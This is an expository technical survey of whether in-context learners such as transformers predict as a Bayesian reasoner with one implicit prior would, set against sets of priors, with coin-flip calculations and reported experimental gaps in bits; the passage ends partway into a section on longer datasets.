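# Whether in-context learners predict from a single implicit prior

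## Priors, predictions and sets of priors

During in-context learning, a neural network's predictions improve with examples in its input while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. A large language model does this when it answers better after seeing a few worked examples in a prompt. Much smaller networks do it on artificial data such as coin flips, for which researchers can calculate the best possible prediction. Researchers usually compare a network's predictions with those of a Bayesian reasoner, who starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible explanations of the data, and shifts probability between those explanations as data arrive. Trained networks often predict much as such a reasoner would. Researchers call the prior that would reproduce a network's predictions, if there is one, its implicit prior.

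An in-context learner may not predict from a single implicit prior. Its predictions could break rules that hold for every prior. Some statisticians and philosophers also argue that even an ideal reasoner should use a set of priors. The example of a single coin shows how these ideas differ.

### One coin, two priors

A coin has an unknown bias, its probability of landing heads. It lands heads on 5 of its first 32 flips. What is the probability of heads on flip 33?

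A task is the hidden quantity that stays fixed within one sequence of data and changes with the next. Here the task is the bias, but in other experiments it might be the slope of a line or the transition probabilities of a random process. A prior over tasks assigns probabilities to biases before the first flip. The likelihood is the probability of the observed flips under a given bias θ, here θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each bias, then rescales the products to add up to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over biases given the data. To predict the next flip, the reasoner averages the biases, weighted by the posterior, which gives the posterior predictive distribution.

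The answer depends on the prior. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses two. Under the uniform prior, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the start, and the average is (5 + 1)/(32 + 2) = 0.176. The general formula for h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2), known as the rule of succession. In effect, the uniform prior adds two imaginary flips, one heads and one tails, which raises the prediction slightly above the raw frequency of 5/32 = 0.156.

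Feder and Urbanke's other prior allows only two biases, 0.2 and 0.8, with probability one half each. Every tail multiplies the odds in favour of 0.2 by four, since 0.8/0.2 = 4, and every head divides them by four. After 27 tails and 5 heads, the odds are 4²² to 1, or roughly 18 trillion to one. The predicted probability of heads therefore differs from 0.2 only in the fourteenth decimal place.

More data does not always make the two reasoners' predictions converge. After 50 heads in 320 flips, the same frequency as before, the reasoner with the uniform prior predicts heads with probability 0.158. The one with the two-point prior still predicts 0.2, because that prior gives zero probability to a bias near 0.156, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

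Both calculations depend only on the counts of heads and tails. A sequence is exchangeable when every reordering has the same joint probability, and flips of a coin with unknown bias are exchangeable under any prior. To the reasoner, the flips are not independent, because each one gives information about the bias and therefore about later flips.

A network can face the same problem. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on many short sequences of flips, with a fresh bias for each sequence. Such training can reveal only the prior from which the biases are drawn, not the bias of the next coin. At test time the weights stay fixed, so the network can infer the current coin's bias only in context, by reading the flips so far. It then outputs a probability for the next flip.

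### Measuring how good a prediction is

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If flip 33 lands heads, the log loss is 2.50 bits for the prediction of 0.176 and 2.32 bits for the prediction of 0.2. If it lands tails, the losses are 0.28 and 0.32 bits. Training a sequence model usually means adjusting its weights to lower log loss.

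A predictor's total loss on a sequence is the sum of its losses on each flip. A predictor that always answers 0.5 loses one bit per flip, or 32 bits over the 32 flips. The reasoner with the uniform prior loses 22.66 bits in total, whatever the order of the flips, and the reasoner with the two-point prior loses 21.30. Each reasoner's total is minus the logarithm of the probability that its prior gave to the entire sequence, so a lower total loss means a higher joint probability.

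KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when the data follow another. If a coin's bias is 0.2, predicting 0.176 adds an expected 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.176) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.824), or about 0.003 bits, to the loss on the next flip. The difference is tiny for a single late prediction, but the right prior matters more over a longer run. On coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, Feder and Urbanke report that the two-point prior reduces total log loss by 2.29 bits over 256 predictions, with exact Bayesian calculation on both sides of the comparison.

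### Reasoning with a set of priors

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of uncertainty. Each event has a lower probability, the smallest that any member assigns to it, and an upper probability, the largest. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) define both this way in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* and note that an event's upper probability is one minus the lower probability that the event does not occur. When the set has only one member, the two are equal, and they reduce to ordinary probability.

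To update a credal set, the reasoner usually applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keeps all the results, dropping only priors that gave the data probability zero. After 5 heads in 32 flips, a credal set made up of the uniform prior and the two-point prior would give heads a lower probability of 0.176 and an upper probability of 0.2. This update does not penalize the uniform prior for predicting worse, although its log loss was 1.36 bits higher. A mixture prior, which is a single prior formed as a weighted average of several, would shift weight toward the better predictor.

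The standard example of a credal set for coins is the imprecise beta model, a set of Beta distributions that the statistician Peter Walley introduced in 1991. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ and acts like *a* earlier heads and *b* earlier tails, though *a* and *b* need not be whole numbers. After *h* heads in *n* flips, it gives heads a probability of (*h* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*) on the next flip. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

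Take all Beta priors of total weight 2, meaning a + b = 2, and update three of them on the 32 flips:

- Beta(0.2, 1.8) starts at 0.1 for heads and moves to 5.2/34 = 0.153.
- Beta(1, 1) starts at 0.5 and moves to 6/34 = 0.176.
- Beta(1.8, 0.2) starts at 0.9 and moves to 6.8/34 = 0.2.

As a approaches 0 or 2, the prediction approaches 5/34 = 0.147 or 7/34 = 0.206, which are the lower and upper probabilities of heads. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) describes whether to include weighted averages of the set's Beta priors as a modelling decision. Including them doesn't change the bounds for the next flip.

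| Data | Uniform prior | Two-point prior | Imprecise beta model, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 head in 1 flip | 0.667 | 0.68 | 0.333 to 1 |
| 5 heads in 32 flips | 0.176 | 0.2 | 0.147 to 0.206 |
| 50 heads in 320 flips | 0.158 | 0.2 | 0.155 to 0.161 |

The interval's width after n flips is 2/(n + 2), regardless of how the flips fall, so it starts at its maximum of 1 and narrows with each flip. A narrow interval means that the priors in the set give similar predictions, but a prior outside the set can still give a prediction outside the interval. The two-point prior, for example, is outside the set because it is not a Beta distribution. Its prediction of 0.2 happens to be inside the interval after 32 flips but is well outside it after 320.

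Using a set of priors removes the need to pick one, but someone still has to choose the total weight. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006), a set of lectures on extending this model to more than two outcomes, interprets the weight as the number of observations needed to halve the initial imprecision, and suggests a value of 1 or 2. With weight 1, the interval after the 32 flips would be 0.152 to 0.182. As the weight shrinks to zero, the interval narrows to the raw frequency, so after a single flip that lands heads, the model would predict heads with certainty. If the set includes Beta priors of every weight, the interval stays at 0 to 1 no matter how many flips are observed.

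### Why theorists disagree about sets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of two coins, one that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and one that has never been tossed. A reasoner with a single symmetric prior gives heads a probability of about 0.5 in both cases, even though only the first number rests on evidence. A credal set can distinguish the two cases, with a value at or near 0.5 for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second. Walley and the philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce favor sets for reasons of this kind. Levi held that a reasoner with a perfectly clear view of the evidence may still conclude that a definite number "would be unwarranted and arbitrary". Joyce holds that the spread of the set should match the range of distributions that the evidence does not exclude. All three think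 that even a reasoner with unlimited computing power should have a set when the evidence is this limited.

Walley also had a formal argument, which *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2007) sets out. Someone about to draw a marble from a bag of unknown contents should treat the possible colours alike. The probability of red should also not depend on whether the other colours count as one category or as ten. A uniform distribution fails the second requirement, since it gives red a probability of one half in the first case and one eleventh in the second. Walley proved that the only coherent model meeting both requirements gives every event that is neither certain nor impossible a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. That model is useless for prediction because its bounds stay at 0 and 1 after any data.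 The imprecise beta model is a compromise whose bounds are 0 and 1 for the first flip but narrow as data accumulate.

Piatti and colleagues show, however, that this compromise works only if the reasoner observes the flips without error. If a camera records the flips and misreads heads as tails, or tails as heads, once in a million times, the interval for the next true outcome stays at 0 to 1 forever. Sets of priors are probably more useful in practice when the reasoner has partial knowledge than under near-total ignorance. Martin (2023), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework*, describes a more ordinary situation, in which an expert knows something about the quantity, for instance that it very probably lies in a certain range, but not enough to justify a complete prior.

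Defenders of a single distribution reply that it already captures the difference between the two coins, because the difference affects how its predictions would change with new flips. After 5 heads in 32 flips, a reasoner certain that a coin is fair still gives heads a probability of 0.5, while one who started with a uniform prior has moved from 0.5 to 0.176. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but adds that it does not explain why anyone would rather bet on the tested coin. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) observes that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who must make a prediction now, but becomes relevant when the person can decline to answer or collect more data first.

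Others think that sets lead to bad choices. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines two bets on the same event, offered one right after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not; the second reverses the payoffs. Accepting both guarantees a $5 gain, so refusing both makes no sense. A reasoner with a single probability always expects to gain from at least one bet, since the first is favorable if the probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%. With an interval from 10% to 80%, each bet has an expected gain under some probabilities in the set and an expected loss under others, and many proposed decision rules permit the reasoner to refuse both. Elga concluded that rational probabilities must be single numbers, but has since acknowledged that some rules for sets forbid refusing both.

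Imprecise predictions are also difficult to score. Log loss is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score only if they report the probabilities they actually hold. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise probabilities. Log loss therefore has no direct counterpart that would reward a predictor for reporting its interval honestly.

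A sequence model gives a single probability for each possible next symbol, whereas a credal set would give a lower and an upper one. That single number does little to settle whether a trained model behaves like a reasoner with one prior, a reasoner with a set of priors, or neither. The midpoint of the imprecise beta interval is (h + 1)/(n + 2) after any data, which is exactly the prediction of the uniform prior, so a reasoner with that set of priors who always reported the midpoint would make the same predictions as a reasoner with the uniform prior. And a network whose prediction changed when the same 5 heads and 27 tails were reordered would not match any prior over biases.

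## Why training on log loss yields a Bayesian predictor

Suppose researchers draw many tasks from one prior, generate a data sequence from each, and train a network to predict every observation from the ones before it. The predictions with the lowest expected log loss are those of a Bayesian reasoner who starts from that prior. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) derives this result for meta-learning, in which a network trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann et al., 2021) gives a short proof and builds a general method on it.

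### From sampled tasks to the posterior predictive distribution

Under the earlier two-point prior, the coin's bias is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The network is not given the bias, so it must make the same prediction about the second flip for every training sequence that starts with heads. Half of all sequences start with heads, and a fraction ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.8² = 0.34 of all sequences start with two heads. So 0.34/0.5 = 68% of the sequences that start with heads have heads as the second flip.

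If the network gives heads a probability q in this situation, its expected log loss is −0.68 log₂ q − 0.32 log₂(1 − q). This loss is lowest at q = 0.68, where it is 0.904 bits. Predicting 0.8, the more probable of the two biases, gives an expected loss of 0.962 bits. Bayes' rule gives the same answer of 0.68. After one head, the posterior gives probability 0.8 to the bias 0.8 and 0.2 to the bias 0.2, so the average bias is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

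Among sequences that start with heads, the two kinds of coin occur in exactly the proportions given by Bayes' rule. A network that matches the frequencies in its training data therefore also matches the posterior predictive distribution, even if nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered".

The general argument has the same structure. Let D be the data so far and y the next observation. Let p(y | D) be the posterior predictive probability of y, and q(y | D) the network's prediction.

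1. Each training example involves a task from the prior, then D and y from that task. The expected loss is the average of −log q(y | D) over all three.
2. The loss depends on D and y but not directly on the task. Averaging over tasks leaves the probability of D times the probability of y given D, and the latter is p(y | D).
3. For each D, the expected loss is therefore the cross-entropy of p and q, meaning the expected log loss from predicting with q when outcomes follow p.
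4. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of p, which is the loss p itself would incur, plus the KL divergence between p and q.

Averaging over D gives the identity that Müller and colleagues prove:

expected loss = average entropy of p(· | D) + average KL(p(· | D) ‖ q(· | D))

The entropy term does not depend on the network. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so only the posterior predictive distribution minimizes the expected loss. In the coin example, the entropy is 0.904 bits, and the KL divergence is the extra 0.058 bits from predicting 0.8. Feder and Urbanke use the identity to measure how far a network's predictions are, on average, from those of the exact Bayesian predictor, by subtracting the Bayesian predictor's loss from the network's.

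Ortega and colleagues call the result amortized inference, because the demanding calculation happens once, during training. They also studied how a network could store what it needs, which for coin flips is only the number of heads and the number of tails. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads one flip at a time and updates a memory, on 100,000 sequences of ten flips. Its memory states formed a pattern much like a grid of head and tail counts.

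### Training a prior-fitted network

Müller and colleagues turned the argument into a method for approximating Bayesian prediction under almost any prior. A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a network that learns from datasets sampled from a chosen prior and outputs posterior predictive distributions. The algorithm needs a prior that can generate datasets and a number K of datasets to draw:

1. Initialize the network's weights.
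2. Draw a task from the prior, such as a random function, and use it to generate pairs (x, y) of inputs and outputs.
3. Set aside m of the pairs, and let the rest form the context D.
4. Give the network D and the m held-out inputs, and have it output a distribution over y for each input.
5. Add up −log q(y | x, D) over the held-out pairs.
6. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this sum, by stochastic gradient descent.
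7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the network has trained on K datasets, then fix the weights.

The size of D varies during training so that the network can handle datasets of different sizes. The trained network takes a real dataset and a new input and produces the prediction in a single forward pass.

A PFN trains only on samples from the prior, which are easy to generate even when the posterior is intractable. It never calculates a posterior over tasks, whereas Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard alternative that simulates draws from the posterior, needs a formula for the posterior up to a constant. Because each training step uses new data, the network has no fixed training set to memorize.

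Some of the match with Bayesian prediction comes from the network's design. Müller and colleagues removed the positional encodings, which normally mark where each item stands in a transformer's input, so the order of the pairs in D cannot affect the prediction. A coin predictor with this design would make the same prediction for any ordering of the past flips, as exchangeability requires, even before training.

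### What squared error leaves open

Many experiments on in-context learning use numerical outputs and squared error instead of log loss. If the posterior predictive distribution has mean μ and variance v, then predicting a number c has an expected squared error of v + (c − μ)², so the best prediction is μ regardless of the distribution's shape. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, average this error over contexts and split it into the Bayes gap, which measures how far the network is from the posterior mean, and the posterior variance, which no network can reduce.

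Different priors can therefore produce the same optimal network under squared error. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example with two unknown regression coefficients and one observation, an output of 1 at the input (1, 1). A Gaussian prior gives a posterior spread smoothly around the coefficients (0.5, 0.5). Under a spike-and-slab prior, which favours coefficients at or near zero, one coefficient probably accounts for most of the output, but the observation doesn't show which. The two posteriors have the same mean, so the mean prediction at the new input (1, −1) is 0 under both priors. However, the predictive distribution has a single peak at 0 under the Gaussian prior and a peak on each side of 0 under the spike-and-slab prior. Log loss can distinguish the two priors because it scores the full distribution.

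For coin flips, squared error and log loss lead to the same best prediction, since the mean of an outcome coded as 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1. For numerical outputs, Müller and colleagues divide the range into intervals and have the network give a probability to each, which lets them train on log loss.

### Several data sources, one predictor

A training set often combines several sources, each with its own prior. Suppose half of the training sequences come from coins under the uniform prior and half from coins under the two-point prior, with no label to tell them apart. The derivation still applies, with the source as one more hidden quantity to average over. The best predictor weights each source by its share of the training data times the probability of the flips so far under that source.

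After 5 heads in 32 flips, the two-point prior's total log loss is 1.36 bits lower than the uniform prior's, so the odds favour it by 2^1.36, or about 2.6 to 1. The best prediction is 0.72 × 0.2 + 0.28 × 0.176 = 0.193. With more flips at the same frequency, the weights shift the other way:

| Data | Weight on the two-point source | Prediction for heads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 32 flips | 0.72 | 0.193 |
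| 50 heads in 320 flips | 0.56 | 0.182 |
| 500 heads in 3,200 flips | less than 0.000001 | 0.156 |

A credal set containing the same two priors would still give an interval from 0.156 to 0.2 after 3,200 flips. Ideal training produces a single prediction, because one weighting of the priors minimizes expected log loss in each context. The initial weights are the sources' shares of the training data. Someone who mixed the sources equally for convenience, with no view on which was more plausible, would therefore get the same network as someone who judged them equally probable.

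The sources can be more complicated than coins. In one experiment, Müller and colleagues generated each dataset from a neural network with a randomly drawn architecture and random weights. A PFN trained on these datasets averages over architectures in a single forward pass, weighting each by how well it explains the data.

Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the total weight on wrong task types falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each new example lowers their odds on average by at least a fixed factor. This condition fails if a coin from the two-point source has bias 0.2, because a reasoner with the uniform prior also comes to predict about 0.2, and further flips then provide little evidence about the source. The odds in favour of the uniform source shrink only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of flips. By then, the remaining weight on the uniform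 source has little effect on the prediction, since the two sources give nearly the same one.

### The premises behind a single prior

The argument that a trained network predicts from a single prior rests on five premises:

1. All training data come from one fixed distribution over tasks and observations.
2. The loss has a unique minimizer, as log loss does.
3. The network has enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive distribution.
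4. Optimization finds the minimum.
5. The training distribution can produce the contexts that the network faces at test time.

If the mix of tasks changes during training, the final network may depend on which tasks came last, and a single prior may not describe it. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayesian prediction to fail when training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources.

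Squared error on numerical outputs determines only the posterior mean, so many priors may fit the network's predictions equally well.

In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Nagler (2023) points out that a real network normally cannot represent the posterior predictive distribution exactly. At best, it learns the closest approximation it can represent, measured by average KL divergence, and this may not correspond to any prior. For example, suppose a predictor uses only the last flip of a coin whose bias is 0.2 or 0.8. Its best estimate of the probability of heads is 0.68 after heads and 0.32 after tails. After one head and one tail, its prediction depends on which came last, so it matches no prior over biases.

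Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap that results from limited capacity and limited data in a simplified transformer that attends equally to every example. With *m* learned features and *N* training sequences of *p* examples each, the gap is at most of order m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the dimension of an input-output pair and *α* describes how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the data. Adding features shrinks the first term but raises the second. Longer sequences do not reduce the last term, so within this bound they cannot fully replace a larger number of tasks.

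Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training finds the minimum loss, and Nagler notes that large PFNs never reach it in practice. Transformers trained on a limited set of tasks can predict as if they had trained on the whole distribution those tasks came from, although this gives them a higher training loss.

The proof by Müller and colleagues covers only datasets with positive probability under the prior. For any other dataset, the posterior predictive distribution is undefined and the loss doesn't constrain the output. To test such a case, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, then gave it prompts that broke the pattern by placing an a after a b. The transformer still equalized the numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of its completions. Two other versions, trained with an additional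 loss on helpful or misleading examples, reached the same test loss but equalized the counts at very different rates.

Contexts that are possible but very improbable cause nearly the same problem. An undated note, *A Research Question*, considers a model trained on sequences of coin flips with bias 1/3 or 2/3 and then tested on a fair coin. Over a long sequence, an exact Bayesian predictor would be nearly certain of one bias or the other most of the time, and its log loss would be about 1.085 bits per observation. Always predicting 1/2 would give a loss of 1 bit. Long balanced sequences are so rare in training that the training loss barely distinguishes a network that makes the Bayesian predictions on them from one that predicts 1/2.

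Nagler makes a similar point about dataset size. TabPFN, a PFN for tabular data, was trained on datasets of up to 1,023 examples, but its predictions keep improving as datasets grow beyond that. Since training did not cover those sizes, Nagler sees no reason to think the network still behaves like a Bayesian predictor on them, and attributes the improvement to the network's structure.

### Documents as draws from latent concepts

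Nobody draws tasks from an explicit prior to produce the text on which language models train. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, carried the argument over by assuming that each document has a latent concept, a hidden variable that shapes the whole document. A biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes concepts more broadly, as anything from a writing style to the parameters of a regression task. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far:

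p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over concepts

A prompt might list two famous people with their nationalities and then name a third. If the model infers the concept that the examples share, it can supply the third nationality. But prompts don't look like ordinary documents. A biography rarely jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the transitions between examples can lead the model to infer the wrong concept.

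Xie and colleagues prove that the inference can still succeed if the evidence within each example, measured by the KL divergence between the right concept and any other, outweighs the error from the joins. Under this condition, the model's most probable answer becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows. The theorem covers only which answer ranks first, so the model could give that answer a poorly calibrated probability.

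The proof also assumes that each document keeps one concept from start to finish and that, given the concept, a hidden Markov model generates the words by moving at random between hidden states that emit them. The prompt's concept must belong to the family of concepts that generated the training documents, and the language model must fit the training distribution exactly. Real documents often change subject, and no one knows the correct list of concepts for them. Any distribution over text is a mixture with one component, so the account is informative only if the concepts describe real structure in the text.

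To test the idea, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five artificial concepts. Transformers trained on these documents became more accurate when the prompt contained more examples and when the examples were longer. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept, when the transitions between tokens were random, or when the prompts used concepts absent from training.

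Their results also show that training loss can constrain behaviour on prompts only loosely. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and answered 81% of prompts correctly, while a recurrent network had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. Reizinger and colleagues prove a more extreme version for the same setting. For any positive bound on KL divergence from the training distribution, however small, some predictor satisfies the bound and still gives the wrong answer on sufficiently long prompts. Such prompts are so improbable in the training distribution that errors on them hardly affect the average loss.

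## How closely trained networks match exact Bayesian prediction

For some priors, researchers can calculate the posterior predictive distribution exactly and compare it with each of a trained network's predictions. On simple coin problems, the network's predictions differ from the exact ones by about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per flip. The differences are larger when the network has few layers, when it has to infer hidden structure from the context, or when the context is unlike anything in training.

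### The first tests, on Gaussian processes

Müller and colleagues first trained a PFN on datasets drawn from a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs correlate, and therefore how smooth the functions tend to be. When the kernel's settings, called hyperparameters, are known in advance, the exact posterior predictive distribution has a simple formula. Müller and colleagues compared the network's outputs with this formula. With two data points as context, the network's means and confidence intervals were so close to the exact ones that their plot marks the differences with arrows. The network also matched the exact predictions on datasets of up to 2,000 examples, and the match became closer as the number of training datasets grew.

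Müller and colleagues then placed priors on the hyperparameters as well, so the function's smoothness and scale were also unknown. The exact prediction has no formula in this case, so they compared methods by their log loss on datasets drawn from the prior, which ranks them by their average KL divergence from it. The PFN had the lowest loss. It was over 200 times faster than MLE-II, the most common method, which uses one best value for each hyperparameter, and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than NUTS, a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm.

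That speed made the design attractive for everyday data analysis, and TabPFN applied it to tables. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) reports that the second version of TabPFN has 12 layers and was trained on datasets of up to 2,048 examples, while its successors have 18 or 24 layers. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists applications in drug discovery, stroke diagnosis and antibiotic dosing. *TabPFN-3* (2026) followed, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) cites newer tabular models from other groups, including TabICLv2 and Google's TabFM. These models' success on real tables does not show how closely they match Bayesian prediction, because nobody can calculate the exact prediction under their elaborate priors.

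### Measuring the gap in bits

Feder and Urbanke made the most detailed comparison so far. They used sources for which they could calculate the exact prediction or approximate it with a tightly controlled numerical error. Their main measure is the gap to Bayes, which is the network's expected log loss minus that of the exact Bayesian predictor. On sequences from the training prior, this gap is the average KL divergence between the two predictions.

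For coins, one small transformer was trained on the two-point prior and another on the uniform prior. Each had two layers and about 117,000 parameters, and trained on 1.28 million sequences. Both were then tested on the same new coins, with bias 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the network trained on the two-point prior had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other's. This is close to the 2.290-bit difference in the exact calculation, and each figure has a standard error of 0.015 bits. On coins from its own training prior, each network's total gap from exact Bayesian prediction was below 0.002 bits over 256 predictions.

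*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) found a similar result in a task with far more possible explanations. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters had to learn a random one-to-one mapping between symbols from examples in its context. Each example eliminates one possible output for the remaining inputs. With eight symbols and three examples, a new input has five equally probable outputs, so the exact prediction has an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Across 2,000 new mappings, the entropy of the network's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average. Within individual sequences, the network's entropy fell in steps, as the exact entropy does, and dropped almost to zero when an input repeated. Entropy measures only how spread out a prediction is, so this comparison is less complete than the KL divergence that Feder and Urbanke used.

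### Learning structure shared between contexts

A coin predictor needs only two counts. Feder and Urbanke's other sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next token depend on the current one. A chain with 64 tokens has 64 transition rows, one for each possible current token, and a sequence of 1,024 tokens contains only about 16 observations per row. A predictor can do much better if it uses what the rows have in common. The sources differ in what that is:

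- With a known encoding, each token stands for a pair, such as a letter and a digit, and the letters and digits follow separate chains. Learning two 8 × 8 matrices takes far less data than learning one 64 × 64 matrix.
- With a hidden encoding, 16 tokens stand for pairs in a way that changes with every sequence. There are 259,459,200 distinct ways to assign the pairs, and the exact predictor sums over all of them.
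- With a shared base, every row is a modified version of one underlying frequency distribution, so seeing a token in any context gives information about its probability in all the others.
- With a uniform base, which serves as a control, the rows have only their overall degree of concentration in common.

Feder and Urbanke also trained networks on an equal mixture of the three 64-token families (known encoding, shared base and uniform base), without labelling which family produced each sequence. The table gives the largest gap, in bits per token, across the context lengths they tested. Where they trained two networks, it uses the worse result.

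| Source | Two layers | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Known encoding | 0.124 | 0.049 (4 layers) |
| Hidden encoding | 0.13 | 0.025 (8 layers) |
| Shared base | 0.220 | 0.007 (8 layers) |
| Uniform base | 0.087 | 0.041 (4 layers) |
| Three families mixed, first four tokens | 0.020 | 0.008 (4 layers) |

The eight-layer networks also trained on four times as many sequences as the two-layer networks in the table, so their advantage does not come from depth alone.

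The shared-base networks used information from other contexts about as much as their prior justified. Feder and Urbanke looked at cases where the current token appeared for the first time, so the sequence contained no direct evidence about what follows it. In one condition, after 64 tokens, the exact predictor saved 0.799 bits over a uniform guess, and the eight-layer network saved 0.793. A network trained on the uniform-base source saved almost nothing in the same situation, which is correct because, in that source, other contexts give no information about the next token.

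The mixture of families directly tests whether a network can combine several priors into one prediction. Not knowing the family adds at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to the exact predictor's loss over an entire sequence. Over the first four predictions, the added loss is 0.176 bits for the exact predictor and 0.209 and 0.212 bits for two-layer networks. The most precise comparisons cover only these early predictions, so they provide little evidence about how the networks weight the families later. Feder and Urbanke prove that the exact predictor sometimes never identifies the family, because some chains are possible under both the shared-base and the uniform-base prior.

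### Tests outside the training distribution

Training directly rewards a network for matching the Bayesian predictor on sequences like those in the training data, so a matching learning curve mainly shows that training succeeded. The training loss barely constrains predictions on other kinds of sequence. If the network also makes the same mistakes on those sequences as a reasoner with the training prior would, that is stronger evidence that the prior describes how the network predicts.

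Feder and Urbanke first took networks trained on the known encoding and secretly shuffled the 64 token labels. The token that used to mean "A3" might now mean "F7", and the new labels stayed the same throughout the sequence. The source was just as predictable as before, and a predictor that treated it as an ordinary 64-token chain would eventually learn it. A predictor that still reads every token as a letter and a digit from separate chains cannot, however long the sequence is. It permanently loses an extra

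H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

bits per token compared with a predictor that knows the true source. Here U and V are the letter and digit under the old labels, U′ and V′ are the next ones, and H is the average remaining uncertainty in bits.

For one group of sources, this formula gives an average loss of 2.237 bits per token as the sequence length goes to infinity. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor lost 2.299 bits per token, the two-layer network lost 2.309, and four-layer networks lost 2.300 and 2.305. Any prior that spreads its probability over all pairs of separate chains would lead to the same limit, as would a set of such priors, so the result is better evidence that the network had learned the letter-and-digit structure than that it had learned the exact prior.

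In the second test, the source changed after 256 tokens, when one or both of the chains switched to new transition matrices. The exact predictor's prior assumes a constant source, so it continues to average the outdated tokens with the new ones. A learner that gave less weight to old observations would recover sooner. The network recovered at nearly the same rate as the exact predictor:

| Source after 256 tokens | Network's extra loss at 1,024 tokens | Exact predictor's extra loss |
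|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.066 | 0.062 |
| One new matrix | 0.239 | 0.236 |
| Two new matrices | 0.416 | 0.417 |

The losses are again in bits, relative to a predictor that knows the true source. Two new matrices added 0.350 bits to the network's loss, about twice as much as one new matrix did. Any predictor that handles the two chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the match between the two columns is a stricter test.

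The coin networks did not match the exact Bayesian predictor in every test of this kind. On a coin with bias 0.4, the exact predictor with the two-point prior soon becomes nearly certain that the bias is 0.2, and after 256 flips its extra loss is 0.151 bits per flip. The network trained on that prior had an extra loss of only 0.130 bits per flip, about the same as a constant prediction of 0.212 would give. Feder and Urbanke also used a coin whose bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. The exact predictor keeps favouring 0.2 until heads outnumber tails, at about flip 256. The network shifted earlier, and after 228 flips its loss was 0.174 bits lower than the exact predictor's. The network trained on the uniform prior stayed within 0.009 bits of its exact counterpart in all of these tests.

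This is probably because training covered the relevant counts under only one of the priors. Every number of heads from 0 to 256 is equally probable under the uniform prior, so training includes them all. Under the two-point prior, a sequence with 102 heads in 256 flips is eight standard deviations from the average for a bias of 0.2 and even further from that for 0.8, so the network almost certainly never trained on one. The relabelled Markov chains probably caused less trouble because their letters and digits, counted separately, still looked much like those of an ordinary training source.

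### Longer datasets and full posteriors

A dataset can also be unfamiliar simply because it is longer than those in training. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, studied this in empirical Bayes, where a statistician estimates many related quantities at once and uses the whole dataset to learn how they are distributed. For example, an insurer might estimate each driver's accident rate from last year's accident counts. A driver with no accidents probably has a rate above zero, and the other drivers' records help estimate how far above.

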